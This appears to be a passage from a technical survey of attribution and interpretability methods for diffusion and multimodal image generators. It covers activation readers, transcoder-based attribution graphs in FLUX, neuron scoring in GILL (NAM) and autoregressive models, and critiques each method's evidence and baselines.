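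Readers can also fail to report certain information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained language models to keep a secret word, such as "leaf", and then trained readers on their activations. In the clearest case, a reader trained on an ordinary model identified the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on the same model that kept the secret. The word was still detectable inside the failing readers, but they had learned not to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only language models and five words. If DAO behaves similarly, it may be worst at reporting whatever nearly all its training pictures have in common, and components responsible for such a property would get misleadingly low scores.

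A reader may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that this often happens with language models. This matters less for attribution than for question answering, because a guess that ignores the activations has zero gradient and can't produce a score. Attribution can still mislead when the reader combines its own knowledge with the activations, as in the umbrella example.

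The swapping test partly addresses this problem. The judge evaluates the finished picture without using the reader, so a successful swap shows that the chosen components affect the attribute in the generator. If the reader had selected them because of an irrelevant clue, swapping them would rarely change the judge's answer.

But the test can't reveal components that the reader missed, because it swaps only the selected ones. It also checks the group rather than individual scores, so if 4 of 32 components produce the whole effect, the swap succeeds even if the other 28 were included by mistake. And because the scores describe step 6 while the swap covers all 28 steps, a component's effect may come from a step at which it wasn't scored.

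There is also no control that ranks components without a gradient, using only how much their outputs differ between the two runs. An early MLP that carries much of the latent might rank high there too. DAO and the vision-language model multiply the same differences by different gradients, so DAO's better results show that the choice of gradient matters, but not how much either gradient improves on the differences alone.

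Yamamoto and colleagues note that they studied one generator and trained each reader only once, so another training run might produce a different ranking. They also used language models as judges without checking the models' judgments against people's. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with the first on over 90% of the reader's answers at step 6, but it did not judge the swapped pictures.

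## Attribution graphs in diffusion transformers

DAO scores each MLP as a whole, whereas an attribution graph can show which computations inside an MLP matter and how they affect later blocks. Its nodes are mostly features, and an edge from one feature to another measures how much the first contributes to the second. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method for language models in *Circuit Tracing*. Mazur and colleagues adapted it to FLUX.1[schnell], which makes a picture in four denoising steps. In their version, DifFRACT, the target score is the input to one internal feature, such as one that is active on red regions, rather than a property of the finished picture.

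### Replacing the MLPs and freezing the rest

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream's MLP in each of the first 16 blocks. A transcoder takes the 3,072 numbers that enter the MLP, expands them into 49,152 features, and predicts the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the active features. At most 1.2% of the features are active for an average token.

The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, with a squared error of 4% to 30% of the output's variance in the image stream and about 1% or less in the text stream. Activations also change as the noise disappears, so each transcoder first rescales and shifts its input by amounts that depend on the denoising step. This adjustment made almost no difference in the image stream, but in the text stream of one block, a transcoder without it needed almost five times as many active features for the same error.

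To build a graph, the researchers run FLUX on a prompt and choose one denoising step. They record the attention weights and the numbers the normalisation layers divide by at that step, then treat both as constants, as *XAI for Transformers* does. The scales and gates in each block are already constant for a given prompt and step. They also add each transcoder's error back as a fixed vector, so the modified model reproduces FLUX's activations for this prompt and step, apart from rounding.

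The remaining computation between an earlier feature and a later one is linear, because attention carries information between tokens with fixed weights and the residual stream only adds up the layers' outputs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images.

### One backward pass for each feature

The target score is a feature's preactivation $h^*$, the number it computes before a ReLU sets negative values to zero. A backward pass from $h^*$ gives the contribution of every earlier feature $i$ at every position:

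$$A_{i\to *} = z_i\,\big[(g\odot\gamma)\cdot d_i\big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, and $d_i$ is the direction that feature adds to the MLP's output. The block multiplies that output by its gate $\gamma$, coordinate by coordinate (written $\odot$), before adding it to the residual stream. $g$ is the gradient of $h^*$ with respect to the residual stream just after that block. The formula is gradient times activation, which is exact here because the path is linear.

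Suppose the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the target is a feature for red. In this invented example, a text feature for red objects has an activation of 5 on the words "stop sign". Its direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the gate is $(2, 0.1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, 1)$. Multiplying the gate and gradient elementwise gives $(1, 0.1)$. The dot product of this with the direction is 0.68, so the feature contributes 5 × 0.68 = 3.4.

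Transcoder errors and the embeddings that enter the first block get contributions in the same way. Together, they account for the whole preactivation apart from a constant $b^*$:

$$h^* - b^* = \sum_{\text{features}} A + \sum_{\text{errors}} A + \sum_{\text{inputs}} A.$$

If a feature for "white" contributes −2.1, the errors 0.5 and the inputs 0.2, the total is 2.0. Adding $b^* = -0.4$ gives a preactivation of 1.6, so the red feature is active even though the prompt specifies white.

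The researchers also hold the MLP outputs constant during the backward pass, so each edge represents only a feature's direct effect. An effect that passes through another MLP appears as a path of several edges. This prevents double counting, much as holding each step's input constant did in the two-step sampler.

### From a million edges to a readable graph

A backward pass from the target shows which features contribute to it, but not what contributes to those features. Each feature needs its own pass, and a typical target would require more than 10,000. Mazur and colleagues stop at 1,000. They repeatedly choose the 50 unexplained features with the largest estimated influence on the target and run a backward pass from each. They put the features that remain unexplained into a separate error term. One graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU, including a check against the original model.

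Influence combines all the paths between two features. The researchers take the absolute weights of the edges entering each feature and rescale them to add up to 1. They multiply these shares along each path and add the products. For example, if a feature supplies 40% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 50% of the target's, that path adds 0.2 to the first feature's influence on the target. Absolute values stop opposing paths from cancelling, so a large influence doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the target overall.

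The researchers then shrink the graph in two stages. First, they merge nodes for the same feature at different positions by adding their edges, which reduces the average graph for image-stream targets from 10,640 nodes to 888. Next, they keep the nodes that cover 80% of each stream's influence, the edges that cover 98% of what remains, and all error nodes. Adding edges across positions can hide opposing contributions. The graph keeps a map of where each feature is active, but the map doesn't show these contributions.

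The average pruned graph still has 337 nodes and more than 20,000 edges. The researchers group features with similar meanings and describe only a small part of the graph, so the explanations also depend on their choices. They have published the transcoders and a notebook that runs the whole procedure.

### Exact sums and the original model

The contributions add up because of how the linearized model is built. They would add up even if the transcoders were useless, because the error terms would then carry everything that the features missed. How much of the total the features account for is therefore more informative. The table gives average shares for 86 pruned graphs:

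| Source of the target's input | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46% | 84% |
| Errors | 30% | 4% |
| Input embeddings | 12% | 6% |
| Small or pruned contributions | 12% | 7% |

In a graph of an image feature, other features account for a little under half of that feature's input. The errors include what the transcoders failed to predict and the contributions of features that the search never reached.

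Without the error terms, the transcoders reproduce FLUX less closely. When they replaced all 32 MLPs at every step, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The pictures kept their composition but differed in small objects and textures. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a perfect match would not prove that the two models work the same way inside.

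Mazur and colleagues therefore also tested their graphs on the original model. They took the 30 most influential features in each graph, removed them one at a time from FLUX, and measured how much the preactivations of the other 29 changed. The average rank correlation between predicted influence and measured change was 0.68 for image-stream targets and 0.55 for text-stream targets. Ameisen and colleagues found 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

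So the graphs rank which features affect which reasonably well, but they don't predict the effects precisely. Both the predictions and the measurements were absolute values, so the test can't confirm whether one feature promotes or suppresses another. It also covers only influential features, in graphs the researchers had chosen for case studies. Long paths are less trustworthy than single edges. In the language model, changes to the linearized and original models had similar effects one layer later, but the effects differed more in further layers.

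### From text to image across denoising steps

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 combinations of a prompt and an image-stream feature at each of the four denoising steps to see how the graphs change during generation. The text stream's share of absolute contributions fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and it was lower at the last step than at the first in all 20 cases. The proportion of edges connecting the two streams also fell, from 14.9% to 2.0%.

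They repeated the analysis at matching noise levels in FLUX.1[dev], which uses 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses 40:

| Noise level (1 = pure noise) | Text share, FLUX.1[schnell] | Text share, FLUX.1[dev] | Text share, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

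The two FLUX models are almost identical by the end, while Stable Diffusion relies on text for longer. Some of that contribution comes directly from the prompt's embedding, which still accounts for 17.2% of the total at the lowest noise level, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. DAO's scores for the same Stable Diffusion model also showed a declining contribution from text tokens.

These percentages cover every edge in a graph, including edges between two text features, so they don't measure the prompt's share of the picture. At the first step, the latent is pure noise, so the model has little besides the prompt to use. At the last step, the latent already contains what the prompt contributed earlier, but it counts as image input in the graph. The graph also has no edges from the summary of the prompt that sets each block's scales and gates, because the linearized model treats those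 scales and gates as constants.

An intervention by Mazur and colleagues supports the pattern. They suppressed the text-stream features for "cat" while the model drew 12 cat prompts from three random starting noises each. Suppression during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppression at the same strength during the last two steps removed it from none. This shows that the text features for "cat" matter early, but not that the image stream takes over, since by the third step the cat might be too firmly established for any change of this strength to remove it. Suppressing image-stream cat features at the late steps would help distinguish these explanations.

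### Features that activation alone would miss

The easiest way to choose features for an intervention is to take those most active on the relevant word. An attribution graph can also reveal contributors that are active on other words. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues compared five features active on "baseball bat" with five contributors active on words such as "batter" and "glove".

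Suppressing the first group often replaced the bat with a related object, such as a ball. Suppressing the second group usually left a plain wooden stick. Human annotators, who didn't know which intervention they were judging, found that the object kept a bat-like shape but was no longer recognisable as a bat in 87.5% of pictures for the second group and 27.1% for the first. With a vision-language model as the judge, the rate for the second group was only 37.5%, because the model still classified many of the sticks as bats. The two groups clearly differ, but the size of the effect depends on whether people or the model judge the pictures.

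Another case involves a feature in the image stream's thirteenth block that is active on reflections in water and mirrors. One feature in the block before it contributes about ten times as much to it as any other source. Suppressing this contributor removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of those. Suppressing the later feature itself affected 48 reflections but left the surface intact in only 18. Suppressing two features with about 1% of the main contributor's score changed none of the 85 pictures. For this target, at least, the scores predicted which of the three contributors affected the reflections.

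### A feature that suppresses cats

Edges can also be negative. In the graph of an image-stream feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text-stream feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested this on 12 scenes with three starting noises each. Negative strengths suppress or reverse a feature:

| Prompt | Intervention and strength | Result |
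|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features at −60 | Cat disappears in 88.9% of pictures |
| Dog | Suppressor feature at −60 | Cat appears in none |
| Dog | Dog features at −60 | Dog disappears in 80.6%, cat appears in 2.8% |
| Dog | Dog features at −20, suppressor at −30 | Cat appears in 36.1% |

Reversing the suppressor alone had no visible effect because other features still produced the dog. Suppressing the dog alone usually left neither a dog nor a cat. Turning the dog into a cat usually took both changes. Testing one feature at a time would therefore not have revealed the suppressor's role, just as it does not reveal backup neurons in the clipped pixel.

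The strengths also differ between the last two rows. Suppressing the dog features at −20 might leave enough of an animal for the model to generate a cat, whether or not the suppressor is changed. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't fully isolate the suppressor's effect. Repeating the last row without changing the suppressor would show whether that change is needed.

Finding such a feature takes some luck or a good guess. Ameisen and colleagues note that their graphs normally include only active features. In a dog picture, a successfully suppressed cat feature is inactive, so it doesn't appear in any other feature's graph. To find it, the researcher has to think of cats and choose that feature as the target.

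### Correcting the colour of a stop sign

FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. As a practical test of the method, the researchers tried to correct the colour by suppressing an image-stream feature for red, either alone or together with three text features that promote it in its attribution graph.

When the prompts asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, suppressing only the red feature corrected fewer than half of the 30 pictures for each prompt. Suppressing all four features corrected 26 to 30 of them. However, suppressing four features might correct more pictures than suppressing one simply because it is a larger intervention.

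Mazur and colleagues therefore compared several ways of choosing the three extra features, using eight prompts and 30 starting noises per prompt. One rule took the features most active on the prompt, and another took those whose activity differed most from a neutral prompt. A third took the features that tend to be active together with the red feature across 48 prompts (co-activation). A single annotator judged the results:

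| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three with the greatest contrast | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects, but this is also uncertain because the gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points when a vision-language model judged the same pictures.

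Most of the damage also came from one of the eight prompts. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry, but in only about three pictures from the other seven prompts combined, so the overall rate depends heavily on which prompts were chosen. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing its associations with red removes the fruit too.

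The graph did better against co-activation in the other two models. In the next table, the vision-language model judged all the pictures, and the percentages cover only cases in which the unedited model had drawn the object in red:

| Model | Co-activation: requested colour, object destroyed | Graph: requested colour, object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 72.1%, 18.0% | 79.3%, 13.5% |
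| FLUX.1[dev] | 62.7%, 31.3% | 81.9%, 7.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 41.4%, 57.6% | 65.7%, 33.3% |

The graph did best on both measures in all three models, which makes a real advantage more likely. But it still destroyed a third of the objects in Stable Diffusion. The researchers also chose the three features from the graph by hand, whereas the other rules were automatic, so some of the advantage may come from their judgement.

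### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph explains one feature at one denoising step. If a red patch is already in the latent, the graph treats it as input and can't trace it to the features that produced it in earlier steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, classifier-free guidance runs the network twice per step, and the graph covers only the run with the prompt. CAD's scores for weights aren't limited to a single step, but they don't show how the parts of the network connect.

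A graph also does not follow a feature to the finished image, because DifFRACT models only 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks and the other 41 come later. The interventions show that some features affect the image, but not how the later blocks turn those effects into pixels. Extending the method to the 38 blocks that process text and image together would take 38 more transcoders, which Mazur and colleagues lacked the resources to train.

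Another limitation of frozen attention is that a graph shows what information moves from one token to another, but not why the model attends to the source token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". Their graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model found that word because it followed "Aunt", since this match happens inside the attention weights.

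Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain such matches. Before the model converts it into a weight, an attention score depends on the vectors at two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;u_i^{\top} W u_j.$$

Feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $u_i$ at the attending position, and feature $j$ has activation $b_j$ and direction $u_j$ at the attended position. The matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. The formula omits biases and reconstruction errors. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the first "Sally" helped attract attention. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature in the relevant heads, the model completed the sentence with generic names for aunts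 instead.

This explains a single score but not the competition between positions that determines the final attention weights. Their implementation also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the edges through MLPs are no longer linear. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces attention layers with sparse components that are easier to interpret. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with such components for a small language model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a language model further to make its attention sparser.

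Applying these ideas to FLUX would be demanding. With 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens, each attention head has about 2.4 million pairs of positions, and each of those has many possible pairs of features.

Given the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX usually draws a cat, although text features for emptiness are active on "without". Amplifying these features only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%, whereas suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the information about emptiness doesn't reach the image stream. If the cause is that image tokens attend to "cat" but hardly to "without", a graph with frozen attention can't explain why they do so.

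## Language models that also produce images

Stable Diffusion and FLUX use a text encoder to process the prompt, and most attribution studies leave this encoder out. Some newer systems replace it with a large language model that can also chat and describe pictures. The language model's neurons help determine what the generated image shows, but the gradient has to pass back through the image generator to reach them.

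### From a hidden state to a picture

*Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov, 2023) describes GILL, a system that connects the language model OPT-6.7B to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing the weights of either. GILL adds eight image tokens to OPT's vocabulary. When OPT produces the first one, the other seven follow automatically. For each token, OPT's last layer outputs a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A small transformer called GILLMapper converts the eight hidden states into the 77 vectors that Stable Diffusion normally gets from its text encoder. Koh and colleagues trained GILLMapper to reproduce the text encoder's output for the same caption, so they did not have to run the image generator during training.

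Let $a$ be the activation of a neuron in OPT, $H$ the hidden states and $C$ the 77 vectors. The derivative of a target score $S$ is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial C}\cdot\frac{\partial C}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial a}.$$

The first factor covers Stable Diffusion, the second GILLMapper and the third the rest of OPT. OPT finishes before the denoising starts, so its neurons have one activation per token instead of one per denoising step. But the vectors in $C$ enter the U-Net at every step, and the first factor adds up their effects over all steps. If a researcher follows the gradient through only the last few steps, the score leaves out the vectors' early influence on the layout. This is easy to overlook because an OPT neuron still gets a nonzero score.

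The derivative is also conditional on OPT producing an image. A neuron whose only role is to trigger the first image token therefore gets a score of zero, although there would be no image without it.

### How NAM scores a neuron

Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed a method called NAM for OPT's roughly half a million MLP neurons. Suppose GILL has drawn a dog on a lawn. NAM first outlines the dog with a segmentation network, so that the lawn doesn't count. It then uses *diffusers-interpret*, the Python package described earlier, to estimate how relevant each coordinate of the hidden state is to the pixels inside the outline. Rescaling these values to between 0 and 1 gives a relevance vector $R$. (The formula treats the hidden state as a single vector, although GILL passes on eight.)

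The next step uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Neuron $k$ adds its activation $a_k$ times its output weights $w_k$ to the stream, so its direct contribution is

$$s_k = a_k\,(w_k\cdot R).$$

This omits everything the neuron does through later layers, for example when an attention head moves its output to another token. Fang and colleagues use the activation itself as a rough indicator of such indirect effects. They normalise both quantities over all neurons and keep the larger value:

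$$\hat s_k = \max\left\{\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\;\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\right\}.$$

For example, in an invented model with three neurons and a hidden state of two coordinates, the relevance vector is $R = (0.9, 0.1)$, so the first coordinate matters more for the dog.

| Neuron | Activation | Output weights | Direct contribution | Normalised contribution | Normalised activation | NAM score |
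|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (1, 0) | 1.8 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| B | 1 | (−1, 2) | −0.7 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Neuron A ranks first because it writes strongly to the relevant coordinate. Neuron C scores almost as high because it is the most active, even though it hardly affects that coordinate directly. Its score may be justified if later layers use its output to draw the dog, but activation alone can't show whether they do.

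The activation term also depends on a neuron's scale. If a developer halved C's activation and doubled its output weights, GILL would produce the same image and C's direct contribution would stay at 0.15, but its NAM score would fall from 0.67 to 0.31. Multiplying the gradient by the activation avoids this problem.

### Gradients in one half of the path

NAM avoids gradients only in the language model, although Fang and colleagues present it as a way to save the computation that gradients require. Its relevance vector comes from gradients. Fang and colleagues explain in their appendix that *diffusers-interpret* uses gradient information to attribute the picture's pixel values to Stable Diffusion's input vectors, and that they apply the same strategy to GILLMapper. Gradients probably take less computation in the language model than in the image generator, because OPT processes a short prompt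 while Stable Diffusion runs its U-Net dozens of times. Continuing the gradient through OPT would take one more backward pass and include the indirect effects that NAM estimates from activation.

NAM also loses the direction of each effect. Suppose three coordinates of the hidden state have gradients of 1, 0 and −1, so that raising the first strengthens the dog, raising the second does nothing and raising the third weakens it. Shifting and scaling these values to fit between 0 and 1 gives relevances of 1, 0.5 and 0. A neuron that writes only to the second coordinate then gets credit for the dog despite having no effect on it, and one that writes only to the third appears neutral even when it weakens the dog.

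The package may report the size of an effect without its sign even before the rescaling, since all ten word scores in its example on PyPI are positive. If so, a coordinate that weakens the dog would look as helpful as one that strengthens it. A neuron's direct contribution in NAM can still be negative, as B's is, but this means only that the neuron lowers relevant coordinates, which could help or harm the dog. The final normalisation then makes every score positive.

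### Reading a neuron's meaning from its output weights

To compare NAM with other scoring rules, Fang and colleagues translated each top-ranked neuron into words. They multiplied its output weights by the matrix that OPT uses to turn its last hidden state into word scores, which shows the words that the neuron promotes most. One top-ranked neuron for a picture of a horse, for example, promoted "horses" and "horse". They then used CLIPScore, a measure based on CLIP, to test how well the words matched the generated picture. The table gives the results for image neurons in GILL and in NExT-GPT, another language model that produces images:

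| Rule for choosing neurons | GILL | NExT-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of perturbing neurons | 0.219 | 0.210 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.242 |
| Gradient | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.394 | 0.386 |
| Activation | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| Activation times effect on the object's word | 0.601 | 0.583 |
| NAM | 0.613 | 0.585 |

The three rules at the bottom do far better than the gradients but score close to one another, with reported spreads of about 0.05. Ranking neurons by activation alone comes within 0.033 of NAM without using the outline of the dog or the relevance vector, so these two parts of the method add little by this measure.

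The gradient rules also used less information. When Fang and colleagues adapted them to images, they differentiated the sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so the result measures a neuron's effect on that sum and ignores the dog's region. In the three-neuron example, A and B would both have a gradient of 1, although they affect the relevant coordinate in opposite directions. A fair comparison would start the backward pass from the signed gradient of the region's score.

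The perturbation baseline is even weaker. To save time, Fang and colleagues perturbed several neurons together and divided the change in output evenly among them. If one neuron in a group of 100 causes the whole change, the other 99 get the same score. This rule can't rank neurons within a group, so the baseline's last place is weak evidence about causal methods in general.

The second-best rule in the table is close to circular, because it chooses neurons whose output weights promote the object's word, and the test then checks whether they promote fitting words. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduced this rule for models that describe pictures in text. The paper measured how similar in meaning the words promoted by the chosen neurons were to the noun in the caption. The rule scored 0.794 in LLaVA and 0.726 in InstructBLIP,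 while gradient times activation scored 0.652 and 0.339. NAM's scores for text neurons include the same product, but its image scores don't, because their relevance vector comes from the picture.

Even without this circularity, the test favours neurons in late layers. Reading words from a neuron's output weights assumes that its output reaches the end of the model unchanged. This is more plausible for late layers than for early ones, whose output later layers still transform. An early neuron could be essential to generating the dog even if the words read from its weights are gibberish. Most of the neurons that NAM selects are in the middle and late layers.

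### An earlier test by ablation

The gradient-times-activation rule in this comparison comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied image captions written by GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer converted the output of an image network into inputs for GPT-J. The target score was the logit of a noun in the caption, such as "horse", so one backward pass scored every neuron without going through an image generator.

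Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28, earlier than those Pan and colleagues found with their rule in other models. Schwettmann and colleagues also translated neurons into words, but only half of the neurons with the highest contribution scores promoted mainly recognisable English words. Schwettmann and colleagues left the rest out of that analysis.

Unlike Fang and colleagues, they included a control, randomly pairing images with words from neurons selected for other images. These shuffled words had a CLIPScore of 21.74, compared with 23.43 for words from the neurons selected for the image itself and 23.62 for complete captions. These scores are on a different scale from those in the table above. The correctly paired words scored close to the captions, but the shuffled words scored less than two points lower, so a CLIPScore is hard to interpret without knowing the score for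 mismatched words.

Their ablation test gives better evidence of how much the neurons contribute. Removing up to 6,400 random neurons hardly changed the probability of the noun, whereas removing the same number of top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered it by 80% on average. The equivalent test for GILL would ablate the top image neurons, regenerate the picture from the same noise and measure how much of the dog remains.

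### Different neurons for the word and the picture

NAM scores neurons separately for the word "dog" and for the picture of a dog. Across 1,000 images, Fang and colleagues found that the two sets of neurons overlap only partly, although both are concentrated in similar layers. In two of their six published examples, a horse and a bicycle, the top neuron is the same for both outputs. For the dog, the top neurons differ, but both promote words such as "dogs".

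They conclude that the important neurons depend on whether the model is producing text or an image. This is plausible, since a word and a picture need different information, but some of the difference may come from the different formulas used to score the neurons. The text score measures a neuron's effect on one word and excludes neurons that promote another word more strongly, while the image score uses the relevance vector. Comparing the overlap in important neurons between a word and a picture with the overlap between two pictures of dogs would show how much variation to expect even when both outputs are images.

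### Why the editing test favours active neurons

Fang and colleagues also used the image neurons to turn one object into another. To replace a dog with a cat, they recorded the hidden state for each and changed the neurons' output weights so that the dog prompt would produce something closer to the cat's hidden state. They compared scoring rules by the size of the weight change needed for a similar edit. Smaller is better, on the reasoning that the right neurons need less adjustment:

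| Edit | Integrated gradients | Gradient times activation | Activation | Activation times word effect | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy to girl | 0.625 | 0.502 | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.350 |
| Dog to cat | 0.540 | 0.321 | 0.259 | 0.288 | 0.255 |
| Cantaloupe to apple | 0.360 | 0.401 | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.316 |

NAM needs the smallest change in all three edits, but only 1.5% to 3.3% less than the next-best rule. Fang and colleagues report an advantage of nearly 15%, which doesn't match these values.

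The size of the change is also a poor measure of whether a neuron has anything to do with dogs. Leaving aside reactions in later layers, the weight changes $\Delta w_k$ have to add up to the difference between the two hidden states, $h_{\text{cat}} - h_{\text{dog}}$. The smallest total change that achieves this is

$$\sum_k a_k\,\Delta w_k = h_{\text{cat}} - h_{\text{dog}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert\Delta w\rVert_{\min} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{cat}} - h_{\text{dog}}\rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}}.$$

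The result depends on the neurons only through their activations. A neuron with an activation of 10 needs a tenth of the change that one with an activation of 1 does, even if it normally contributes to lawns, so it makes sense that the three rules based on activation did best. The comparison also omits how often the edits succeeded and how well they preserved the rest of the picture.

### Models that generate image tokens

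*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) divides models that both understand and generate images into three types. In the first, which includes Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, a language model passes hidden states to a separate diffusion transformer, much as in GILL. In the second, which includes Transfusion and BAGEL, one transformer processes text and also predicts the image by diffusion, so the same neuron can act on words and at every denoising step. In the third, which includes Chameleon and Emu3, a tokenizer represents an image as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, and the model predicts these codes one after another, like words, instead of using diffusion.

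A model of the third type again outputs a probability that can be differentiated. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that each step of a language model is a classification over its vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain it. *DEX-AR* (2026) applies this to text answers about pictures. For each new word, it computes gradients with respect to the attention maps and gives more weight to heads that attend to the picture rather than the text. It scores regions of the input picture, but the same backward pass could score neurons.

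Image tokens complicate this because no token means "dog". Each one typically encodes the appearance of a small patch, so its probability can explain a bit of brown fur but not the animal. A researcher could instead add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the dog's region:

$$S = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{dog}} \log p(x_t \mid c,\,x_{<t}),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. With the finished tokens as input, the model can compute all these probabilities in one forward pass, and one backward pass then scores every neuron. There is no chain of denoising steps to go back through.

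The price is that the gradient treats the tokens already chosen as fixed. Suppose an invented picture has two patches, and $p$ is the probability that the first shows part of a dog. If it does, the second patch also shows a dog with a probability of 0.9; otherwise the probability is 0.1. The expected number of dog patches is

$$p + 0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 1.8\,p + 0.1.$$

Raising $p$ slightly therefore increases the expected number of dog patches at a rate of 1.8. With the first token fixed, the gradient of the two patches' dog probabilities includes only the effect on the first patch, a rate of 1. It leaves out the other 0.8 because the choice of token jumps from one code to another and so has no useful derivative.

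Fixing the tokens also affects which neurons get credit. Once the dog's head is in the sequence, the model can predict much of the body from it, so neurons that continue an existing dog may outrank those that led the model to start drawing one. Limiting the score to the dog's first few tokens would reduce this, although those tokens may not yet look much like a dog.

Other models, such as Infinity, predict a coarse version of the whole picture and then add finer versions, rather than generating it patch by patch. A researcher therefore has to decide which scales to include in the target score. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) tracks concepts in such models across layers, scales and positions, and describes their interpretability as "largely underexplored".

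*Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) scores individual MLP neurons for memorisation using UnitMem, which measures how selectively a neuron responds to one training example. In a large model that generates images from coarse to fine, memorisation at the first scale was low and mostly in the earliest blocks, because the model's only input at that scale is the image's category. UnitMem uses activations rather than gradients, so a high score shows that a neuron responds to a particular training image, but not that it helps reproduce that image.

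## How attributions are tested

Nobody knows which neurons draw a dog, so researchers can't check an attribution against a correct answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) notes the same problem for classifiers, where the correct heat map is unknown. Researchers instead use the scores to make a prediction, usually about what will happen when they change the network, and then test it. Checking the result is harder for an image generator than for a classifier, because someone has to interpret a picture.

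### Predicted and measured change

The most direct test is to change some components, measure the target score again, and compare the change in score with the change predicted from their contributions. A close match shows that the gradient gives good estimates for changes of that kind and size. The estimates may still be poor for other components, so CAD's test on random weights provides little evidence about the accuracy of its estimates for the top-scoring weights.

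Studies often report how well the predicted drops match the actual ones as a correlation, which ignores scale. If the scores predict drops of 1, 2 and 3 and the actual drops are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is a tenth of the true value. A high correlation is therefore enough for ranking neurons, but not for claiming that one of them supplies a third of the redness. Reporting the average error as well would reveal errors in scale.

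A generator's target score can also be only indirectly related to the finished picture. CAD's target for removing a church is the distance between two noise predictions, and even predicting that distance perfectly wouldn't show that the church is gone. Researchers therefore also have to check that the finished picture changes with the target score.

### Ablation and broken images

If ablating the top-scoring neurons removes a dog from the image, those neurons were apparently necessary for generating it. But the ablation may have put the generator into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the dog would also disappear if the whole image became incoherent.

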